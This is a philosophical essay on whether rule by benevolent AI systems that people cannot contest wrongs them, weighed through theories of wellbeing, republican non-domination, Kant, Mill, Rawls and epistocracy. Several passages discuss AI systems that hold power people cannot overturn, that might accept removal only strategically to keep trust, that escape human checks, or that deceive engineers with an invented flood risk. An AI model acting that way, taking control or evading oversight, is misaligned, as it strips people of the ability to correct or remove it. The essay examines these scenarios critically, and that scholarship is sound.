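According to *objective list theories*, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. These theories easily explain what is wrong with the experience machine, which supplies pleasure but only the appearance of the other goods. It is harder to explain why these goods belong on the list, or how something could be good for a person who doesn't care about it. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's requirement that a person's good connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware.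 So a critic who tells Ines that her life lacks achievement needs to give her a reason to care about it.

*Perfectionists* think the goods on the list are good because they exercise capacities characteristic of human beings. The philosopher Gwen Bradford has used this idea to explain achievement, which she defines in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) as a difficult and competent process that leads to a product. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top is not. Competence means roughly that people know what they are doing, and it leaves room for luck, as in the discovery of penicillin.

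Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason. On this view, an achievement can be valuable even if its product benefits nobody, as when a runner crosses a finish line in record time. A useful product adds further value.

This account helps the critics less than they might hope. Difficulty depends on the person doing the task, so a machine that does it better doesn't lessen the person's achievement. Bradford herself mentions people who bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. When Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, nobody thought less of the climb because they could have brought oxygen. By this standard, Ines's learning the cello would be an achievement even if machines all over town could play Bach.

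Some philosophers think Bradford ties achievement too closely to effort. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing Bradford's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describes a poet whose superb short poems come in effortless bursts. The poems seem to be achievements, yet the poet hardly uses her will to write them. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) proposes that achievements can express any of a range of human capacities, not only the will. If so, an order that makes life easy threatens achievement even less.

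### Sen on well-being and agency

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value, including those that don't benefit her. A campaigner who ruins her health to free political prisoners has lost well-being, but if the prisoners are released, she has succeeded as an agent.

Sen also distinguishes between getting the result you aimed at and bringing it about through your own efforts. Suppose one of Ines's friends spent her twenties trying to eradicate malaria, and then the AI systems did it in a month. Her goal has been met, but she had almost no part in it. She doesn't wish the disease back, which would be monstrous, but she may still feel that she has lost something.

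Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may eat equally little and be equally undernourished, but the person who is fasting could eat, so she has chosen her hunger. Sen thinks we can't tell how people are doing from what they have and do unless we also know what else they could have done.

This helps explain the difference between the plain test order and variant A, where people can vote the systems out. Daily life may be identical in both, but people in variant A keep the systems when they could dismiss them, just as someone who fasts goes without food she could eat. The comparison is imperfect because a person who fasts decides for herself whether to eat, whereas Ines has one vote among billions.

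Sen's distinction also creates a problem for anyone who argues that the test order fails at *welfare*. If agency and well-being are separate, Ines's well-being could be complete while her agency is poor. The order would then have failed her in some other way, and a defender who promised only well-being would have kept the promise. Sen does allow that choosing can itself be part of living well, but the welfare objection works only if choosing is a substantial part of it.

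### When machines do everything better

Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, announced his retirement in November 2019, three years after losing four games out of five to the computer program AlphaGo. He said that he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Lee had lost the chance to be the best, but on Bradford's account beating a human opponent was as much of an achievement as before, because Go had not become any easier.

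Losing first place matters less in most of life, since few people are the best at anything. The philosopher John Danaher worries about a broader loss. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and he welcomes its end. But he fears that automating the rest of life will undermine human achievement. A surgeon who hands over to a better machine no longer cures anybody, and if she stays on to clean the equipment, she has only a minor part in the cure.

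Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia*, goes further and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In the shallow version, people lose their jobs but can still exercise to stay fit, study to learn things and take trouble over their children. In the deep version, a pill keeps them fit, an implant gives them satisfaction, and they have to do almost nothing themselves. The test order doesn't have to go that far, and Ines still has to practise her scales, but nothing in its description rules it out. Systems designed to meet every need might well go on to remove the need for effort.

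Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, makes a related complaint about Banks's Culture in *Amputation of Destiny*. He compares its ruling Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children go to war against the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children make little difference. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without Aslan. He argues that the Culture's citizens likewise need someone to need them, and the Minds don't. He doesn't think sending them to help other civilisations would solve this, because these are "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash".

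Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligent minds out of the areas where people make their lives or changing people's emotional make-up. Redesigning people so that they aren't bothered by superintelligent minds would produce something close to variant C. He would like people to grow gradually into greater minds. A commenter on the essay replied that at least one person would want to do this as fast as possible and would soon far surpass everyone else.

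### Games and chosen difficulty

People can also make difficulties for themselves. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts rules against this because they make golf possible. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply everything on request, and argued that playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone who builds a house by hand in this utopia is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works out something already stored in the computers.

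In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher argues that a life of games allows a kind of flourishing, though not the traditional kind. His book compares a "cyborg" utopia, where people merge with their technology, to a "virtual" one, where they devote themselves to games. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he prefers the virtual one because cyborgs would depend too much on technology and would still have to work.

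Bradford's example of a marathon runner suggests that a goal counts even if nothing depends on it. Yudkowsky, however, objects that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. It helps to separate the skill in an activity from the difference it makes.

Imagine that two doctors each cure a child of a dangerous infection, using the same treatment with the same skill. One works alone on an island. The other works in Ines's town, where the AI systems watch every case and would correct any mistake. Both have done something difficult and done it well, and their work has caused a result of great value. But if the doctor in the town had not come to work, her patient would have recovered anyway. Many of us might rather be the doctor on the island, but almost all of us would want our own child treated in the town.

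So redundancy still allows achievement but makes it matter less to other people. The main dispute is whether this makes the doctor's own life worse. A hedonist will say it does only if it upsets her. Suits had doubts about his own utopia. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper predicts that its people will decide that lives made only of games are hardly worth living, and will convince themselves that hand-built houses are better than the ones the machines provide. This is a character's prediction in a philosophical dialogue, and no experiment has put people in such a world for long enough to test it.

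Some goals depend on who pursues them, however good the machines are. If a friend wants Ines to play at her wedding, a better cellist can't take Ines's place. Arena Magazine lists this "gift of purpose" among the answers Bostrom considers, along with honouring traditions and making the universe more interesting. The gift works only if the friend really wants Ines to play. If the friend invents the wish to give Ines something to practise for, Ines has only the kind of cute little role Yudkowsky describes.

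### Challenges from a benevolent ruler

Suppose the AI systems accept all these criticisms. They could leave the tidal barrier to the town's engineers, keep quiet about theorems that mathematicians want to prove for themselves, and step in only to prevent serious harm. The barrier would take nine years longer and leak a little at the northern end, but Ines's neighbours would have built it. Their work would be difficult and competent, and it would make people safer. But nobody could change the order's course or remove the systems.

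There are limits to what such a ruler could offer. If the systems made up a flood risk to keep the engineers busy, the engineers would be deceived about what their work achieved, as they would be in an experience machine, even though what they built was real. The systems would have to hold back openly, and the engineers would always know that help was available. The systems also could not hold back everywhere. Finding a cure for a childhood cancer might be a researcher's greatest possible achievement, but if the systems already had the cure and kept it from patients for her sake, they would be letting children die and no longer meeting everyone's needs. They could leave people free to fail at theatres, expeditions and perhaps harbours, but not at much that people desperately need to go right.

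The welfare objection therefore counts heavily against a version of the test order in which the systems do everything, but much less against one in which they leave people plenty to do. It also applies to some orders that people control. Variant A could leave its citizens with nothing difficult to do between ballots, and so could a fully automated democracy with an elected human government. On this view, who rules matters only because it affects what everyone else has left to do.

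Ines's neighbours might be happy building their barrier and still object that the systems could take the job back tomorrow. They would be objecting to the systems' power over them, even though their lives were going well.

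## The case that rule no one can contest is domination

Ines's neighbours have an old complaint. To the Romans, a slave whose master let him do as he pleased was still a slave, because everything he did depended on the master's will. Some modern philosophers, who call themselves *republicans* after the Roman republic, have built a theory of political freedom on this idea. On their view, the AI systems *dominate* Ines even if they never interfere in her choices, because they have the power to interfere and she doesn't control that power.

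The republican complaint is about how Ines stands towards her rulers, so neither more comfort nor more interesting work would answer it.

### Freedom as having no master

Republicans hold that having a master is what makes people unfree. They reject the view that freedom is just the absence of interference, because they find its implications absurd. On that view, slaves with an easygoing owner are fairly free, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his owner's moods and keep out of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a colony whose empire barely governs it. If the colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, the same view implies that its people have become less free.

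The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to turn this thought into a theory. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he gave three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can

1. interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain of the other's choices.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, because she speaks with his permission and he could withdraw it. She may not know that he has this power, though he must know it himself.

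Power is "arbitrary" here when the people subject to it don't control it, even if it is neither cruel nor unpredictable. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. If he refuses to return them sooner, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

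The choices that matter most are those Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Ines does all of these things without interference. But the systems could end her cello lessons tomorrow, and nobody could make them reverse the decision.

Every government interferes with people, so republicans have to explain how anyone could be free under one. Pettit answers that a government's power is not arbitrary if people can effectively contest a decision that ignores their interests or ideas. Ines's objection to the tidal barrier does not meet this standard, because it could not have stopped the work.

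Pettit also has a rough test for whether people have enough protection, the *eyeball test*. Free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of what the other could do to them. The test doesn't require perfect security. A rich neighbour might be able to make your life difficult, but if he would plainly lose his reputation by doing so, you have no need to defer to him.

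One objection, which goes back at least to William Paley in 1785, is that complaining about domination is just an indirect way of asking for security. On this view, we dislike masters because they tend to interfere, and we would have no reason to dislike one who was certain never to do so. Pettit answers that the possibility of someone gaining power over you should trouble you only to the extent that it is likely. But if someone already has that power, you have a further complaint, however unlikely he is to use it.

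The two worries nearly always occur together under human masters, because no human master is perfectly safe. The test order separates them, because its rulers will never turn on anyone. People who still object to being under their power must object to the power itself, as republicans do. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Republicans can't prove this to someone who shares Paley's view. They can only point to the kind slave owner and ask whether his slaves have anything to complain about.

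### Kant on paternal government

Immanuel Kant made a similar objection to kind rulers in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He imagined a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children. The subjects rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness to want them to be happy at all. Kant called this the "greatest conceivable despotism". He argued that people disagree about what happiness is, and that nobody may force their own idea of it on anyone else. He thought a state should secure each person's freedom to seek happiness in their own way, as long as others have the same freedom.

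The test order is only partly paternal in this sense. The systems don't tell Ines how to be happy, and they closed the harbour to protect other people's homes, not to improve her. Kant's test for a law was whether an entire people *could* agree to it, and they could easily agree to a flood barrier. But he also thought that subjects of a paternal government have no rights, only a ruler who treats them well, and that does describe Ines. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* lists another of his definitions, that a state is despotic when the same person makes the laws and carries them out, as the systems do in her town.

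Kant's strongest arguments apply to variant B, in which the founders approved the order once and for all. He held that nobody can sign away all their rights, because such a contract would remove the right to make contracts and so cancel itself. He also held that nobody can agree to become like a domestic animal, even if the owner promises never to maim or kill him. And he argued that a people can't fix its religious doctrines for ever, because that would stop its descendants from correcting past mistakes. The founders in variant B bound Ines, who was born eleven years later, to something much more sweeping than a fixed religious doctrine.

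Yet Kant is an awkward ally for republicans today. He denied that subjects may ever resist the head of state, even a tyrant, and left them only the "freedom of the pen", the right to criticise in public, which Ines already has. He defended this right partly by arguing that a well-meaning ruler may still make mistakes, and that to assume otherwise would make him more than human. But the systems are more than human in the relevant way, and had allowed for Ines's objection before she wrote it. Robert S. Taylor argues that Kant never stopped supporting enlightened absolute monarchs, but saw their rule as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarch would begin; the test order has no such transition.

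### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be our master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers took control, people would survive at the computers' sufferance, and that with luck they might keep us as pets. Most people who worry about this remark ask how to make sure that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything, stays friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that we should worry about being pets even if the AI is friendly. A dog can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it. Likewise, by Pettit's conditions, a superintelligence that could interfere with us as it liked would make us unfree, however fond of us it was.

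Sparrow considers three proposals for avoiding this conclusion, one of which is an AI that interferes only when doing so is in our interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power that serves our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it when we thought it had stopped serving them.

Another proposal is an AI that asks us what we want and then carries it out, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he argues that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to reasons, and citizens who remain unconvinced have to be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so even if it consulted us every day, it could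 stop whenever it chose.

Finally, designers might build an AI that never wants to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits. As long as the machine could harm us if it wanted to, he says, we still depend on what it wants. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that such a machine would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. A machine with a fixed idea of our interests might also pursue something we no longer recognised as our interests.

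He supports all this with the eyeball test, arguing that we could never face a superintelligence as equals and so would pander to it as cats and dogs do to us. This may be true of many possible AI rulers, but it is doubtful in the test order. Ines told the systems that they were wrong about the harbour and lost nothing by it. The systems don't bear grudges, and flattery doesn't work on them. She seems to have no good reason for fear or deference, so she may pass the eyeball test even though the systems meet all three conditions for dominating her. Pettit would answer that her confidence has to rest on laws and norms that restrain the powerful, not on their good character. If so, the case for domination rests on the three conditions, and the eyeball test adds little to it.

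Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But he allows that in some circumstances we might be right to accept life as an AI's pets, as long as we recognised it as a threat and not a promise.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning like this:

1. We should want to be free.
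2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Two further premises support the third:

5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in that way.

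Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being who could intervene in the world but might never have done so. Sparrow's replies seem to apply to God too. God's goodness gives us no control over what God does. If God consulted us first, we still couldn't remove God from power. God can't want to do evil, but believers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. And nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also wish that God did not exist, whether or not they believe that God does.

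Luck has shown that republicans must either object to the perfect ruler of traditional religion or find something wrong with the premises. Objecting is a problem for them only if that conclusion is plainly wrong, and some people would accept it without much distress. The case of a superintelligence also differs from that of God, because people would build the superintelligence, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. That affects who is to blame for our having a master, but we would have one either way.

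Luck recommends giving up the first premise, and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and they slowly become decadent and afraid. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible under a ruler that would interfere only when interfering was right.

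Luck finds support in parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults resemble children. He concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided that the superintelligence was the right kind of agent. He isn't confident that it would be.

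The alien case is a good one, because ordinary republican remedies fail in it. All of humanity wants the massacre, so people would use any control they had over the AI to stop it from interfering. Giving the aliens a share of the control would still leave humanity under a power it could not overrule. Yet the case supports only a narrow power to prevent atrocities. The systems in the test order decide everything, including whether a town keeps its harbour. A ruler that gave people as much freedom as possible would surely leave more decisions to them.

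Luck's closing claim doesn't follow from his examples either, because a loss of freedom can be worth accepting and still be bad. Someone who breaks an ankle jumping from a burning house was right to jump, but the broken ankle is still bad for them.

Sparrow's argument has a matching weakness. If "we should want to be free" means that freedom is one good among others, the argument gives us one reason against a friendly superintelligence, which its benefits might outweigh. The flat conclusion in step 4 follows only if freedom outweighs everything else, which is hard to believe after the alien case. Sparrow's concession about accepting life as pets suggests that he doesn't believe it either. He and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and that we would be less free. They disagree about how much this matters, and neither offers a way to weigh it.

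### An AI that cannot want to harm us

The test order's systems never turn against people. Suppose they also can't, because nothing could ever make them want to. Such a machine could still be an agent, despite Sparrow's doubt. As Luck points out, most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and we still count them as agents.

It is harder to say whether the machine would have the power that republicans object to. A slave owner might be so gentle that he could not bring himself to whip anyone. His slaves would still be slaves, but perhaps we think so because he could sell them, or die and leave them to someone else. If he were immortal and unable to sell them, their complaint about the whip would seem much weaker. They could say that he would whip them if he wanted to, but we have assumed that he can't want to.

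Their other complaints would remain. An owner who can't be cruel can still decide where they live and what they do all day. Likewise, systems that could not want to harm anyone could still choose between building the barrier, raising the sea wall and moving forty thousand households inland, all of which might be kind. Designers could remove this discretion only by settling every question in advance, and then Ines would live under the designers' will.

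If an AI system is unable to want something, that removes domination only over the matters this inability settles, and republicans disagree about whether it is enough even there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably constrain it. They could accept a publicly known, unbreakable limit on the systems even if nobody could ever change it. Others, including Pettit, require the people affected to control the power themselves, so it matters to them who set the limit and who can alter it. A limit that people chose and can revise is like Andrea's arrangement with Bob. If they can never revise it, they are in the position Andrea would be in if Bob had thrown away the keys.

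On the more lenient view, a community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail without dominating anyone, as long as it always followed known rules and proper procedures. This is an awkward consequence, because few people would want to live in such a community.

### Rule by automation

Some writers in this tradition think that machines could make us *more* free. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) start from the discretion that human officials have in applying the law. In some places, a police officer may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if voters approved that standard and people can complain afterwards, one officer still decides whether you are searched today. A traffic camera makes no such decision. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems have no will to impose on anybody, apply the same rule to everyone so that people can plan around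 it, and give nobody a reason to be deferential.

One objection is that a machine may simply pass on the will of whoever installed it. A bank could write its own interests into the program that decides who gets a loan. Sparks and Jayaram agree, and say that automation reduces domination only if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone could accept as relevant.

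In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, because they shape what people think and do while users have almost no way to hold anyone accountable. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas makes a similar claim about AI systems that seem more harmless. Hamilton sees no conflict with Sparks and Jayaram, since all three want someone to be accountable for what the machine does.

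Another objection is that domination doesn't require a will. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone, but the authorities would reliably punish him only for attacking men. On her view, the women suffer domination because the society gives them a lower standing, whether or not a mugger turns up. If she is right, removing officials' wills from the process does not by itself make anyone freer.

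Sparks and Jayaram are also somewhat uneasy about machine justice. You can resent a judge who sends you to prison, and the judge may feel that resentment. You can criticise a machine, but it makes no sense to blame one. They suggest that being able to blame each other may be part of what makes rulers and ruled members of the same community.

Even if all these objections fail, the argument doesn't extend to the test order. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram exclude advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its own picture of the world. The systems that compared the barrier with its alternatives easily meet this standard, because they worked out new plans for a new situation. Besides, the machines Sparks and Jayaram recommend apply laws that people have made, whereas Ines's rulers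 also make the laws. A traffic camera in her street might free her from a policeman's moods because it doesn't use judgement. A machine has to use judgement to govern a town well, so it lacks that advantage.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers defenders of the order a better reply. He thinks people's real objection to slavery and caste is to being inferior to another person. On this view, an institution can't be anyone's superior, although the officials who run it can. If no officials run the AI systems, and the systems aren't persons in the relevant sense, then Ines and her neighbours are equally powerless but none of them is inferior to anyone.

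Pettit objects that on Kolodny's account goodwill can solve the problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the problem were inferiority, it would be solved if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted his power, even if the law stayed the same. Readers who think Nora would still have a complaint have reason to think Ines has one too.

### What would make the order free

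Pettit divides a state's dangerous power into three parts: the power to keep people in, to single some of them out, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. The test order has all three. Ines has nowhere else to go, because the systems govern the whole world. They have never singled anyone out unfairly, but no independent court could stop them if they did. They also decide the laws.

He proposes familiar remedies: a right to leave, laws that treat like cases alike, courts that the rulers do not control, a say in who governs, and ways for individuals to contest particular decisions. When these work well enough, people can accept decisions that go against them. If the state decides to build a prison behind your house, you have reason to think that this was just tough luck and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. In the plain test order, Ines can also be sure that no hostile will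 was at work, but her assurance depends entirely on her rulers' character and not on anything that she or anyone else controls.

Variant B does little to help. Pettit holds that people can uphold a constitution by leaving it unchanged, but only if they could take steps to change it. The founders approved the order freely but had no control over it afterward.

Variant A is much better because people there could dismiss the systems, even though they never have. The ballot lets voters keep or dismiss the systems but gives them no means of persecuting Ines, so it doesn't make the majority her new master, as some critics of Pettit might fear it would. Similarly, drivers jointly prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

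But a yes-or-no vote every ten years doesn't let people contest single decisions, which variant A would also have to allow to meet Pettit's standard. A tribunal outside the systems' control might be able to halt work on the barrier, hear the town's case, and order a different plan. Ines could still lose, but her loss would then really be tough luck.

It is unclear whether any of these powers would be real. In variant A the systems hand over power when they lose a vote, but the description gives no reason why they do. If they do it because they think they should, people's vote depends on the systems' permission. Slaves are likewise still owned even if they have a very good owner who promises to free any of them who asks.

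Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal power to override a ruler isn't enough if people can't use it in practice. A ruler far more capable than its subjects might accept removal because it values doing so or because its construction makes refusal impossible. A third possibility, that it is too weak to refuse, contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable. Rost adds that such a system might also conclude that accepting removal would help it govern by keeping people's trust. For a republican, neither values nor reasoning solves the problem, because both leave the decision with the system. The system would have to be built so that it can't refuse, and Rost says that nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable.

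Rost's other worry is that the usual checks would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators with their own economists can still question its governors and eventually replace them. These checks work separately because the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If they couldn't judge a ruler's work at all, publishing its reasons, questioning it and punishing it would all become useless. Ines found no fault in the reasoning about the barrier, but she couldn't know which alternatives the systems had left out.

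Rost applies tests designed for human governments to something defined as beyond human understanding, so his result may seem inevitable. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and algorithms used in criminal sentencing doing worse. This is a fair answer, but his conclusion still depends on how often people would be unable to understand a ruler's reasons. Many public decisions depend on things people understand perfectly well, such as who gets flooded and who loses a place to swim.

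Stopping someone also takes much less skill than doing their job. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse an operation, and the refusal is effective because other people will enforce it. People under a superintelligence could have the same power to refuse if something besides the ruler's goodwill enforced it.

Rost suggests using several AI systems with different aims to check one another. A rival system could tell Ines which alternatives the planners had ignored, and might help enforce a vote to remove the planners. But if the systems answered only to each other, she would still be ruled by a group she could not contest. People would need to choose which systems advised them, and to make the final decision when the systems disagreed.

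They would also need to be able to manage afterwards. If nobody had run a hospital or a power station for two hundred years, people might have a real vote and never dare to use it. Under Variant A, many people would have to stay in practice at governing, even though they would sometimes make worse decisions than the AI. People who can stop a good ruler will also sometimes do so when the ruler is right. For example, if Ines's town had an effective appeal, it might keep its harbour and flood.

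An appeal would give Ines only a veto. She could stop the barrier, but the systems would still have written every plan the town was allowed to consider.

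## The case that people must help decide their own future

With co-authorship, Ines's town could draw up its own plan for the harbour, argue about it for two winters and build it. Some philosophers think people have a claim to a share in such decisions even if their rulers would never decide badly, though they disagree about why.

### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill judged governments by their effects, yet in *Considerations on Representative Government* he rejects the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants for the sake of argument that the despot makes good laws, taxes fairly and appoints the best officials. He points out that this concedes a lot, because such a ruler would have to see everything and would still have only twenty-four hours in a day. AI systems could overcome those limits, so the argument against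 rule by AI depends on what happens to the people they rule.

Mill thinks most people exert their minds only when they expect to use the results. Under a good despot they can at most make suggestions, so few bother to learn about public affairs, and those who do get no practice in applying what they know. People who have nothing to do for their country also stop caring about it. In the end they treat an unwelcome decision like bad weather. Ines's friends were already doing this when they discussed the harbour for ten minutes and then changed the subject.

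Mill's remedy is practice in public affairs. He argues in *Considerations on Representative Government* that under the best form of government, every citizen has a voice and at least occasionally holds a public post, even if only a local one. He thought that most jobs were routine and gave people little reason to think beyond their own wants, whereas public duties made them consider other people's interests.

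He also argues that each person is the only safe guardian of their own interests. Most members of Parliament in his day wished working people well, he says, but they never looked at a strike as a worker would. This is a good argument against well-meaning rulers who don't know what their subjects' lives are like, but it has little force against systems that had taken Ines's feelings into account before she wrote to them.

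Mill's historical evidence doesn't apply well to the test order either. He warns that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too feeble to resist the cruel Tiberius, but the test order will never have a ruler like Tiberius. Some of his evidence about passive peoples is prejudice about "Orientals" and southern Europeans. His prediction that people will become duller and more selfish if their rulers do all their public thinking for them is still plausible, but nobody has observed a people under rulers like these.

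The systems might try to prevent this by encouraging debate and leaving local affairs to local people. In Mill's example of a despot who does so, people form their own opinions, and eventually most of them oppose him on something. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional monarch. If he refuses, he must suppress them or face a conflict he will eventually lose. The systems wouldn't lose such a conflict, but they too would have to choose between giving way and overruling an informed public.

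Mill also thinks that any real education makes people want to run their own affairs. If he is right, the contentment in the test order suggests that people there have been poorly taught. That may well be true of variant C, where the order shapes what people want. But someone could study politics carefully and conclude that the systems should keep governing.

### Donahue on what a people can achieve

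Philosophers call rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. Estlund does not think the prospect of better rule by the wise defeats the case for democracy, but he thinks democrats need a clearer answer to it than they have so far. Kogelmann (2022) objects in *Finding the Epistocrats* that there is no way to identify the competent voters. Another common objection is that any test of competence would favour groups who are already well off, although *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* finds this much weaker than it seems.

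Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections fail when the ruler is an AI more likely to be right than any person or group. This could be true of the two just mentioned. Nobody votes in the test order, so it doesn't need to sort good voters from bad ones, and its rulers don't belong to a privileged class.

Donahue thinks a different objection succeeds against every form of epistocracy, namely that none gives *a people*, as opposed to the individuals in it, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

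Suppose two countries abolish the death penalty. In one, campaigners gradually change their neighbours' minds and win after forty years of defeats. In the other, AI systems abolish it in a single morning. Prisoners are equally safe in both countries, and individuals in both may be equally kind. But only the first country's people have done something as a people that they can be proud of.

This objection applies even if the AI always finds the right answer, so it is unusually well suited to the test order. Giving people interesting work would not be enough to answer it. Even if the systems let Ines's neighbours build the barrier themselves, the systems would already have decided the moral question of whether to give up the harbour.

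But other people may be harmed while a country learns what is right. If the first country executed five prisoners a year during its forty-year argument, two hundred people died before it decided. Nobody could decently tell them that their deaths were helping to give the country a moral record. So the objection can't justify leaving grave injustices for people to correct, though it can justify leaving them other questions, such as how much land to return to the wild or what the living owe to the memory of the dead. Getting these right would usually be a smaller achievement than ending a great wrong.

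A sceptic will also ask who benefits from the record. If it matters because citizens take pride in it, its value lies in their welfare, and the systems could give them other things to be proud of. If it matters apart from anyone's welfare, Donahue needs to explain why any individual should give up anything for it. One answer is that we already care about such records. Many people are ashamed of what their country did before they were born, even though the shame does them no good.

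### Whether an AI ruler could pass Rawls's and Christiano's tests

The American philosopher John Rawls asked what makes political power legitimate when the people subject to it disagree about how to live. His answer was the *liberal principle of legitimacy*. As Rost summarises it, power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Its use must also be justifiable by *public reason*, meaning reasons that all citizens can understand and assess.

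The systems gave Ines reasons of that kind for closing the harbour. Rost doubts that a superintelligence could always give such reasons. Its reasoning may be *opaque*, because people lack the tools to see it, or *incomprehensible*, because people couldn't follow it even if they saw all of it. Better tools might make opaque reasoning visible. But if a system governs better than we do by thinking in ways we can't, Rost expects its reasoning to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it had to stick to reasoning we could follow.

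This probably overstates the problem, because finding a plan and justifying it are different tasks. The systems might search a million designs in ways no human could follow, and then defend their choice on the ordinary ground that it protects the most homes. Ines would have to trust their forecasts, but she would also have to trust the engineers' forecasts under an elected government.

The constitution is a bigger obstacle. Rawls included equal political liberties, such as the right to vote, among the basic liberties. In *The Law of Peoples* he called a society that honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions a "benevolent absolutism", and he denied that such a society was well ordered. The plain test order fits this description almost exactly.

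Defenders can still ask why no reasonable person could endorse such a constitution, given how well it works. Part of Rawls's answer is that equal political liberty supports people's self-respect. That explains why giving some citizens less political liberty than others harms them, but in the test order no one has any, so Ines has no less than her neighbours.

Thomas Mulligan argues that objections to epistocracy (rule by the wise) based on public reason would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Plenty of thoughtful people object to letting ignorant voters decide who goes to war. If a reasonable objection makes epistocracy illegitimate, theirs should make democracy illegitimate too. Mulligan concludes that public reason needs a better account of which objections are reasonable. Until it has one, Rawls's principle rules out the test order only if we already think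 people may reasonably insist on having a say.

According to Rost, Thomas Christiano's principle of *public equality* requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can *recognise* as equal treatment. This supports democracy because citizens disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each tends to see the question from their own position. Giving everyone one vote is a form of equality that even people who lose the vote can recognise.

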